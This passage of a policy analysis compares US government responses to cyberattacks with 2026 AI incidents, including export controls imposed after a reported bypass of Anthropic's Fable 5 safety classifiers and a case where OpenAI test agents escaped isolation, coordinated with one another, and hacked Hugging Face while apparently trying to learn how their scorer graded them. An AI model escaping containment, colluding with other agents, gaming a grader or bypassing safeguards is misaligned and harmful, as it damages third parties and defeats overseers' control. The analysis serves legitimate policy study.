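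A president can easily renew an emergency, while letting one lapse can end the sanctions and rules that depend on it. The grid emergency of 2020 lapsed before much depended on it. Likewise, if an AI emergency lasted long enough for companies and agencies to build their procedures around it, a later president would probably have a reason to keep it whether or not the original danger remained.

### Grave incidents with no emergency of their own

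Cyberattacks on Estonia began on 27 April 2007, after the government moved a Soviet war memorial in Tallinn. Floods of internet traffic overwhelmed the websites of parliament, ministries, newspapers and banks in waves over about three weeks. Ministers accused Russia, but Estonian courts convicted only one person, a student living in Estonia. The government asked allies for technical help and did not invoke Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. NATO leaders did not agree until 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5.

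A cyberattack on Albania in 2022 tested NATO's 2014 agreement that such attacks could trigger Article 5, its collective defence clause. On 15 July hackers took down the government's online services, which the public relied on because the state had closed many of its counters. Investigators traced the attack to Iran, which was angry that Albania sheltered an Iranian opposition group. Prime Minister Edi Rama considered invoking Article 5 but decided against it. On 7 September he instead broke off diplomatic relations with Iran, which he could do without the agreement of NATO allies, and gave its diplomats 24 hours to leave. Two days later the US Treasury sanctioned Iran's intelligence ministry, using powers already available under the cyber emergency declared in 2015.

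The theft from the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps federal staff records, was worse than anything in Albania in that nobody could undo it. Hackers took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints and background-check files on 21.5 million people, which detailed debts, drug use and foreign contacts. The agency found the intrusion in April 2015, only weeks after Obama had declared the cyber emergency. He could have used the emergency to respond but did not. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect but also expressed some professional admiration for the operation. Punishing China for ordinary espionage would have been awkward because American agencies also spy on other governments. The personnel agency's director resigned. In September, Obama and President Xi Jinping agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking, but the agreement did not cover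 traditional spying.

The SolarWinds hack was also espionage, but the outcome was different. Russian spies hid malicious code in an update to the company's network software, and about 18,000 customers installed the update. The attack became public on 13 December 2020, and CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the software the same day. On 5 January 2021 officials said the hackers were probably Russian, and on 15 April the White House formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

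That day Biden also declared a national emergency over the "harmful foreign activities" of the Russian government. SolarWinds helped bring it about, but so did a long list of other grievances, including election interference and attacks on dissidents abroad. As after the Sony attack, the emergency came several months later and covered much more than the attack itself.

### Colonial Pipeline

Colonial Pipeline learned on 7 May 2021 that hackers had broken into its computers. Its pipeline runs more than 5,500 miles from Houston to New Jersey and carries 100 million gallons of fuel a day, according to Safety+Health's *FMCSA issues emergency HOS exemption after cyberattack on pipeline*. That was about 45 per cent of the fuel the East Coast used, according to The Hill's *Regional emergency declaration issued over pipeline shut down after cyberattack*. The hackers' ransomware had hit business computers,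 and the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. It paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered about half. The FBI named DarkSide as responsible on 10 May.

On Sunday 9 May, three regional administrators at the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates lorries, declared the first federal emergency, a regional one covering 17 states and the District of Columbia. FMCSA's *Regional Emergency Declaration Under 49 CFR § 390.23* (2021) suspended limits on working hours and some other safety rules for drivers carrying fuel to the affected states. Rules on licences, insurance and drug testing stayed in place. The administrators attributed the shutdown to "network issues" and did not mention an attack.

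Other agencies followed. On 11 May the Environmental Protection Agency let three states and the District of Columbia sell petrol that did not meet the usual standards. Later that day it extended the waiver to 12 states until the end of the month, according to S&P Global's *US EPA expands emergency fuel waiver to 12 states* (2021). The transport department allowed overweight loads, and several governors declared state emergencies. Drivers queued for fuel, and thousands of filling stations ran dry, partly because of panic buying. Colonial restarted the pipeline on 12 May, but the lorry regulator kept its emergency declaration in force in ten states until as late as 18 June, according to FMCSA's *Extension and Modification of the Amended Regional Emergency Declaration* (2021).

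These federal orders relaxed rules so that fuel could move, but they required nothing of pipeline companies. On 27 May, however, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued a binding security directive. Operators of critical pipelines had to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, appoint a coordinator whom officials could reach at any time, and compare their defences with TSA's guidelines. Before that, TSA had told pipeline operators only what they "should" do, and had explained in its guidance that the word imposed no duty, according to the National Security Archive (2021), a research institute.

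TSA issued the first directive under a law that lets it skip public notice and comment when it must act immediately to protect transport. Such a directive lapses after 90 days unless it is ratified by a board that includes Cabinet members or their deputies and a representative of the National Security Council. The board ratified the first directive on 3 July, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021). A second directive, announced on 20 July, required operators to take specific protective measures, write a recovery plan and review the design of their systems. The board ratified it on 17 August, according to a later notice.

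TSA could act in 20 days because Congress had given it the power in 2007 to regulate pipelines. For 14 years it had left that power unused and worked with the industry through voluntary guidelines. Pipeline & Gas Journal (2022) reported that by early 2021 most industry insiders expected binding rules, and Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines* mentions several earlier calls for them. The idea of binding rules therefore predated the attack, which mainly affected their timing, much as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict. The rules covered only operators that TSA considered critical, and the law firm DWT (2021) pointed out that many other pipelines remained under voluntary guidelines.

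TSA issued the pipeline requirements without consultation because it could not wait, and the haste caused problems. Pipeline companies found the requirements inflexible and confusing, according to SecurityWeek, and TSA later rewrote them to give operators more freedom in how they met the goals. But TSA kept the requirements in force, and they are now in their sixth year. The board ratified similar directives for railways in December 2021, as a Federal Register notice shows, and TSA extended the second pipeline directive for another year in July 2024, according to DHS (2025). TSA's *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review* (2026) estimates that about 100 respondents spend 80,231 hours a year on the pipeline requirements and related reviews, or roughly 800 hours each.

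Ordinary rulemaking has been far slower. In 2022, partly because of Colonial and SolarWinds, Congress passed a general duty to report cyber incidents. The final rule was due by September 2026, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Poireault (2026) reported in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* that companies were still waiting for it on 28 September.

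The response to Salt Typhoon, the Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies that became public in 2024, has been weaker still. The Federal Communications Commission adopted a binding ruling on network security in January 2025 and withdrew it in November under a new chairman. In September 2026, two senators proposed a group of officials and companies that would write voluntary best practices (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). Unlike Colonial, Salt Typhoon caused no queues, and callers could not tell that it had happened. This may explain the weaker response, but so may the change of administration, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

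### A threshold that nobody has used

American terrorism insurance law is an example of Congress writing a precise trigger in advance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 required them to offer terrorism coverage again and committed the government to sharing very large losses. The government pays its share only if the Treasury secretary certifies an event as an "act of terrorism".

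The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) sets out the test for certifying an act of terrorism. The act must be violent or dangerous, must cause damage in the United States, with narrow exceptions, and must be committed by one or more individuals trying to coerce the public or the government. Insured property and casualty losses must reach $5 million. The government pays nothing until the industry's losses from certified acts pass $200 million in a year. Insurers collected about $64.1 billion in premiums for this coverage from 2003 to 2025.

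No Treasury secretary has ever certified an act of terrorism. Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther (2018) make this point in the title of their paper, *A Successful (Yet Somewhat Untested) Case of Disaster Financing*. Obama called the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing an act of terror, but the Treasury did not certify it. The relevant insured losses were small, and certification could have hurt some victims, since businesses that had declined terrorism cover might have lost their claims. Officials can have good reasons not to use a formal status even when they apply the label freely.

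An AI accident would have trouble meeting this test however much it cost. The Treasury report says the programme can cover cyber losses only if they come from a certified act. An agent that wrecked a payment system by mistake would not be an individual trying to coerce anyone, though a terrorist attack using the same agent might qualify.

The programme has been useful even though no attack has been certified. Every year the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack and asks insurers what they would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, report that at least 90 per cent of the relevant insurers respond and that the whole programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. They propose a similar exercise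 for AI, arguing that war games already explore AI disasters but rarely estimate their financial cost systematically.

The main difficulty, which they acknowledge, is that AI disasters could be much larger and less predictable than a bomb or a plane crash, with one failure setting off others, so loss estimates could be very wrong. Even so, rough estimates for several kinds of AI failure would give officials something to compare a real event with on its first day, when they would otherwise have only the developer's account and the headlines.

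### How far the comparison with AI holds

Some AI incidents are easier to attribute than other cyberattacks. Investigators took three days to name the group behind the Colonial attack, 25 to name North Korea after the Sony attack, and 23 to say that the SolarWinds hackers were probably Russian. If an AI agent runs on its developer's servers, the developer may be able to tell from its records within hours which customer gave it which instructions. But it may still be unclear who is to blame if the agent did something that neither the customer nor the developer wanted. Sanctions have to target a person, company or government, and in that case there might be none to punish. If someone downloads a model and runs it on private computers, the developer has no such records, and investigators face the same problem as in any other hack.

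Every presidential emergency described here concerned foreign hackers, suppliers, companies or governments, largely because IEEPA requires a foreign threat. These precedents therefore apply well to Chinese theft of an American model or a foreign gang's use of one, but much less well to an accident at an American laboratory. Costa Rica's government and the authorities in Louisiana and St. Paul could act without showing that the threat was foreign, but they were mostly repairing public systems.

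Visible damage seems to have sped up the response to the Colonial Pipeline attack. Officials who learn of a dangerous AI capability may have no damage to show, which puts them closer to the officials who worried about Chinese electrical transformers. In the transformer and telecoms cases, presidents declared emergencies readily, but binding rules took months or years. An AI company can release one or more new models in that time. A process that slow would be a poor way to deal with a single model, though it might suit a lasting concern such as foreign access to computing power.

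The biggest difference may be who holds the evidence. FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, uncovered the SolarWinds attack, and thousands of other customers could then search their own networks for traces. Colonial controlled the facts about its own computers, but anyone could see whether fuel was arriving. When an AI model misbehaves inside the company that built it, often only that company has the logs, the model and the staff who understand both. Colonial was the victim of a crime, but an AI company may be responsible for the accident and so have more to lose by telling officials everything. After the Colonial attack, TSA first required prompt reports from companies it had already identified as critical. A similar duty for AI would depend on the company recognising that something reportable had happened, and officials would have few independent ways to check.

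## Case study: the June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models because of a warning from Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released that week. Commerce issued a binding order less than a day after Amazon told the government. Anthropic and the Trump administration were already in court over another security measure.

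### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's terms for national security customers barred them from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept, but Anthropic refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and he and Hegseth publicly accused the company of endangering national security. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). No American company had received this designation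 before, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

Anthropic sued in California on 9 March (Beck, *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*, 2026). Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so the company also had to go to court in Washington. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court there that the California court had already suspended one of the designations on 26 March. In August a California judge ruled that this designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). The Washington court upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain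 risk*, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems.

In that dispute, officials had objected that Anthropic restricted its models too much, but in June they objected that it restricted Fable too little. Both complaints could be sincere, because soldiers and the general public are different users, but many people suspected that officials held a grudge against Anthropic from the earlier dispute.

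### Mythos in the spring

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The company offered the model only to vetted organisations that wanted to find and fix flaws, through Project Glasswing, a programme that had about 200 members by June.

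Government cyber specialists had access too. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, citing The Economist, reports that their tests caused serious concern. According to its headline, the model got into National Security Agency systems under controlled conditions. If this second-hand account is right, some officials were alarmed about Mythos well before they heard from Amazon. Outsiders had also gained access to the restricted model in April, using information from a data breach.

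The public response was calmer. In May Dan Richard, a senior technology official at the CIA, called models like Mythos a "reflection point" for agencies that hold sensitive information (Defense One, *Advanced AI models bring government to 'reflection point,' CIA official says*, 2026). Anthropic says it worked with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, the National Cyber Director's office and others from about late April on what became the voluntary testing order of 2 June. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. These officials were monitoring the technology, and their work with Anthropic was voluntary.

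### From release to removal in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, to leave a margin for error.

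A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody had objected. Another told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night with its researchers' report. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe.

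Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, which required a licence for foreign access to either model, arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., Fable was offline for everyone. In ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the Associated Press called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

For comparison, the Transportation Security Administration issued binding rules 20 days after the Colonial Pipeline attack, which was quick by government standards.

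### Eighteen days of restrictions

Anthropic's technical staff talked to officials almost every day after the letter. British Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked Trump to exempt Britain, but Trump refused, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), and requested answers by 26 June. They asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether the department had tested competing models against the same standard. They also asked who in the administration would decide when the models could return, which they apparently could not tell from the public record.

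Legion LegalTech, the customer with developers in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June. It said it had built its platform on Fable and had a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion wanted a judge to cancel the order and planned to ask for an injunction in the meantime.

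Three days later Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5 for what he called "certain trusted partners", in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). Foreign employees of Anthropic and of those partners could use the model again. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, as Axios reported, and left the restrictions on Fable in place. The more dangerous model came back first, though to a small group, which makes sense if officials worried mostly about who could use the technology.

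Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June and wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic explained the settlement in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), saying it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research.

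These promises were voluntary, but Anthropic made them while a licence requirement was keeping its best product off the market. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, treats the settlement as a pause in the dispute rather than an end to it.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the administration's side on X on 13 June, drawing on what he said he had gathered from conversations inside and outside government. He wrote that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way to bypass the barrier between Fable and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, officials asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks said the administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the problem.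 Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that he also found it hard to see how a bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon could be anything but serious.

Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the bypass. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. It also argued that no company could release a new frontier model if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a product.

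Anthropic later published test results showing that three weaker models found the same flaws that Amazon's report said Fable had found. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders had reached a similar view. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents.

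The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic's tests support its claim that this bypass gave attackers little they did not already have. But Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, so the safeguards were all that separated the public from Mythos's abilities. Anthropic expects somebody eventually to find a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. An official who learned that outsiders had got past the safeguards within days might worry about the next attempt even if this one was harmless. The dispute is then over how much a small breach reveals about the chance of a large one. Anthropic argues that it reveals very little, because the classifiers were deliberately set to block safe requests as a margin, and the Amazon technique only unlocked requests within that margin.

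According to one source cited by Semafor, the White House was also motivated by a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not raised this in their talks about the bypass. Unlike Amazon's report, the suspicion would explain why Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, when Amazon had tested Fable's safeguards, and why he justified the order by citing the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. But the evidence for this explanation is weak because it comes from a single anonymous source.

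Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, whose bureau runs export controls, defended the decision before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had contacted the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When Representative Pramila Jayapal pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre. He also said the letter had needed no interagency review because the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to approve a letter that creates the need for a licence.

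His answer about CAISI is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI could still have thought the remaining risk too high, but its role is hard to interpret. A letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June, the day of Fable's release, that the White House was reining in the centre.

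### Is using a model an export?

When someone in Toronto asks Fable a question, they receive an answer, but the model stays on a server. Whether Anthropic has exported or "released" anything depends on what the controlled item is. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three candidates.

| Possible export | Whom a control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Mainly foreign staff who work with them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
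| Dangerous answers | Foreigners who receive technical help with controlled items, such as tools for cyber attacks | Lutnick's letter restricted the models and identified no such item |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Commerce had long treated remote use of software as outside its controls |

The weights are the easiest thing to justify treating as an export, because anyone who has them can run the model. But a control on weights alone would not have affected Fable's customers, and it would have denied access to some of Anthropic's own researchers, perhaps including people who could fix the safeguards.

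To cut off foreign customers' access to Fable, Commerce had to treat use of the model as a release. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department concluded that remote access to cloud software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on the department's website in June. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely, so its supporters evidently did not think existing law already covered such use.

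Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a reply Commerce might make, that access could gradually give away the technology itself because foreign laboratories can train a model on another model's answers. Anthropic has complained of this practice, called distillation. The essay sees no reason to treat it differently from reverse engineering. Engineers can slowly and imperfectly recover source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the program as a release of its source code. Commerce also explained in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release.

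The provision on military intelligence also fit poorly. It allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick applied the requirement to every foreigner in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign engineers. He did not explain what military-intelligence use he had in mind, or mention cyber security or Amazon's report. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, wrote that export laws were "not a roving license to ban unsafe products" and that the letter was so badly drafted that it might not cover chatbot access.

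Rozenshtein was more generous, finding the legal theory at least plausible on its face, unlike the Pentagon's designation. But he thought that to justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. The letter's other provision, on interim controls for emerging technology, also gave Commerce an argument, but the four House members asked whether the department had followed the accompanying public process.

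A declared emergency would have brought its own legal problems. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia, which rest on IEEPA, already cover some cloud services. The president could perhaps have relied on the emergency he declared in 2019 over telecommunications and computing products instead of declaring a new one. But the Harvard Law Review essay calls this route "even shakier". The 2019 order concerns technology entering the United States from foreign adversaries, and Fable was an American export. Legion's lawsuit also invoked the exemption for informational materials. The Treasury's sanctions office has no direct equivalent of a private letter that creates a licence requirement, so a measure under its powers might also have taken longer.

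Legion's complaint also argued that no existing export classification covered access to AI models in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, but Kessler's testimony in July suggests that Commerce still claims the power to impose them.

### The critics and the case for the government

On Sunday 14 June Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, and other security specialists published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. SC Media later counted 126 signatories, at least 26 of them current or former security chiefs. The signatories argued that checking code for flaws is ordinary defensive work and that other models could do it, including a Chinese one that anyone could download. Stamos said that Fable could show that a flaw was exploitable, but that only the Mythos models could turn that into an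 autonomous attack, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). He thought the order took tools away from defenders while Chinese attackers kept theirs.

Some of the signatories' colleagues criticised them. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the controls, said signatories were playing down abilities that they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, pointed out that Project Glasswing's limits already prevented most defenders from using Mythos. His objection does not apply to Fable, which was on general sale.

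The R Street Institute doubted that the order could keep the technology from a determined foreigner, because software can disguise a user's location and an American could ask Fable a question and forward the answer. It also found the policy inconsistent, because Trump had signed an order ten days earlier that ruled out mandatory licences for frontier models, and now one company needed a licence. The institute warned that foreign governments would see American AI as something Washington could switch off, and look for other suppliers.

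Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, makes the best general case for acting. Anthropic and its supporters assume that a government should restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do. A government could instead restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, even if other models on the market have the same ability. A country cannot take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may mean acting too late. Testing one model is also easier than comparing it with every other model in the world.

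Other facts also support the government's case. Officials first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily and issued the order when it declined. The order was reversible, and Anthropic fixed the bypass within three weeks. Amodei had argued that month that the government should be able to block a frontier model that poses unacceptable risks, though he wanted outside assessments and protection against political favouritism.

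Hoefer's argument would support restricting Fable only if officials applied the same test to its rivals. An administration official told Axios that they did not regard other models as threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. That rule is usable, but Amazon's report did not show that Fable had surpassed that bar, because weaker models could do the same things. Officials would have had a stronger case if they had published their own tests of Mythos and explained why they no longer trusted Fable's safeguards.

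Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a severity scale for bypasses, which could supply part of the missing standard. Bypasses would be scored on how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. The Amazon finding would probably score low on added ability. Unlike the government's cyber scale, this one could be used to grade a dangerous discovery before anyone had suffered harm, but officials would not have to follow it.

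### Who was heard, and why Commerce used a letter

Amazon's warning reached the top of the government within hours. Gizmodo reported that officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had learned of the research from Jassy. An independent researcher with the same finding would probably have waited much longer for an answer. Amodei also had access to officials and explained to them that Friday why he thought the bypass was minor, but they sent the letter anyway. Amazon had the advantage of calling first, with a written report and no obvious motive to exaggerate, since the order would hurt a company in which it had invested billions.

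The officials' choice of export controls is easier to explain than their assessment of the danger. They first told Anthropic to take both models down, though Sacks described the request as one to fix Fable or withdraw it. Neither version of the request singled out foreigners. But no statute clearly let officials order an American company to withdraw an AI model, and the 2 June order was voluntary. An export letter needed only the commerce secretary's signature. The letter could formally restrict only foreigners, but Anthropic could not tell them apart from Americans, so it had to take both models down for everyone, as officials had first asked.

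The Information reported that officials had been considering AI controls based on export law for some months, so they may have been waiting for an occasion to use the idea, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict. The order of events also fits the Paris School's emphasis on routine tools better than the Copenhagen School's emphasis on public persuasion. Sacks made his public case the day after the letter, and CIA Director John Ratcliffe made the most dramatic comparison on 30 June, the day the controls ended. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), he said it would not be wrong to describe the abilities of frontier models as "akin to digital nuclear weapons". He did not mention Anthropic, and much of his speech was about adopting new technology faster. He said the comparison had come up in conversations with the president's advisers but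 gave no dates. If those conversations took place before 12 June, such language may have influenced the decision in private.

Hegseth welcomed the controls and wrote that each day proved the Pentagon was right to throw Anthropic out. Sacks insisted that the earlier disputes had nothing to do with the controls. The June events cannot show which of them described the administration's motives more accurately, because Anthropic had both the model that officials feared most and the worst relations with the administration. Kessler told the House committee that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not use the voluntary process. If he is right, the next company may give in before officials send a letter, and outsiders will have even less evidence of what officials would have done.

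## Case study: the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. Federal officials issued no binding order in response. A month earlier they had used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market over a bypass that had harmed nobody.

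METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and they seem mainly to have been trying to learn how an automated scorer would grade their test.

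Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, but the models and datasets its customers use were unharmed, according to ISI Defense's *Security Advisory*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents also got into systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and into a user's account at another service.

### The first ten days

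The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*. A developer can quickly identify an attacker from its records only if someone at the company knows to check them.

OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. Two days later, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Kratsios runs the White House science office, which is not a security agency, so this was only loosely security monitoring.

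The FBI declined to comment, according to Combs (2026) in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, but it may have opened an investigation without announcing one. No agency appears to have publicly graded the breach on the federal severity scale, and there is no sign that officials formed a coordination group like the one they set up after SolarWinds. CISA does not appear to have announced a formal response either. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that the agency had already taken a secondary role that spring in the government's work on AI models that can hack.

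Members of Congress reacted faster, partly because several had proposals ready. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had suggested before the disclosure that companies be required to submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before release. He now called the breach "precisely why" such testing was needed. Six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits by auditors whom the Commerce Department would accredit. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents in late June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

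On 29 July, Nolan (2026) reported that more than 1,200 AI workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta wanted Washington's help in planning a slowdown. The next day, 15 policy advocates and researchers asked Trump for a federal investigation with independent auditors. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they called the breach a "warning shot" and said the government had not yet released a clear process for evaluating such dangers. They also asked for clearer rules but did not suggest using emergency powers. No federal investigation of that kind appears to have followed.

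Meanwhile, OpenAI needed the government's goodwill. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington that week to press for a quick release of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) described the company as seeking government approval, although the June executive order had made government review voluntary.

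### Private talks in August

On 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to discuss how the government would review frontier models before release. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) linked the talks to recent incidents in which models had seemingly gone rogue. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the talks produced a voluntary framework.

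The White House did not plan to publish the framework, and only companies that might take part would see the details, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". On 9 September, a coalition of advocates was still asking Trump to release the text, in a letter published by ARI (2026).

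A government review before release would probably not have prevented the breach. The model that did most of the hacking was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended for the public, according to Otto (2026), whose account in *OpenAI* describes the company's technical report. The danger arose during OpenAI's testing, so a review would have had to begin much earlier to catch it.

OpenAI restricted network access during tests and promised to alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem, with an automatic pause if nobody resolved it. In August it said it would slow the development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems. A regulator might have ordered steps like these, but OpenAI chose them itself and can reverse them without outside approval.

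### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Moran on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The draft on Lieu's website is timestamped 13 July, eight days before the public knew that OpenAI was involved, although the bill's timing made it look like a response to the breach. The breach drew attention to an existing proposal, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict.

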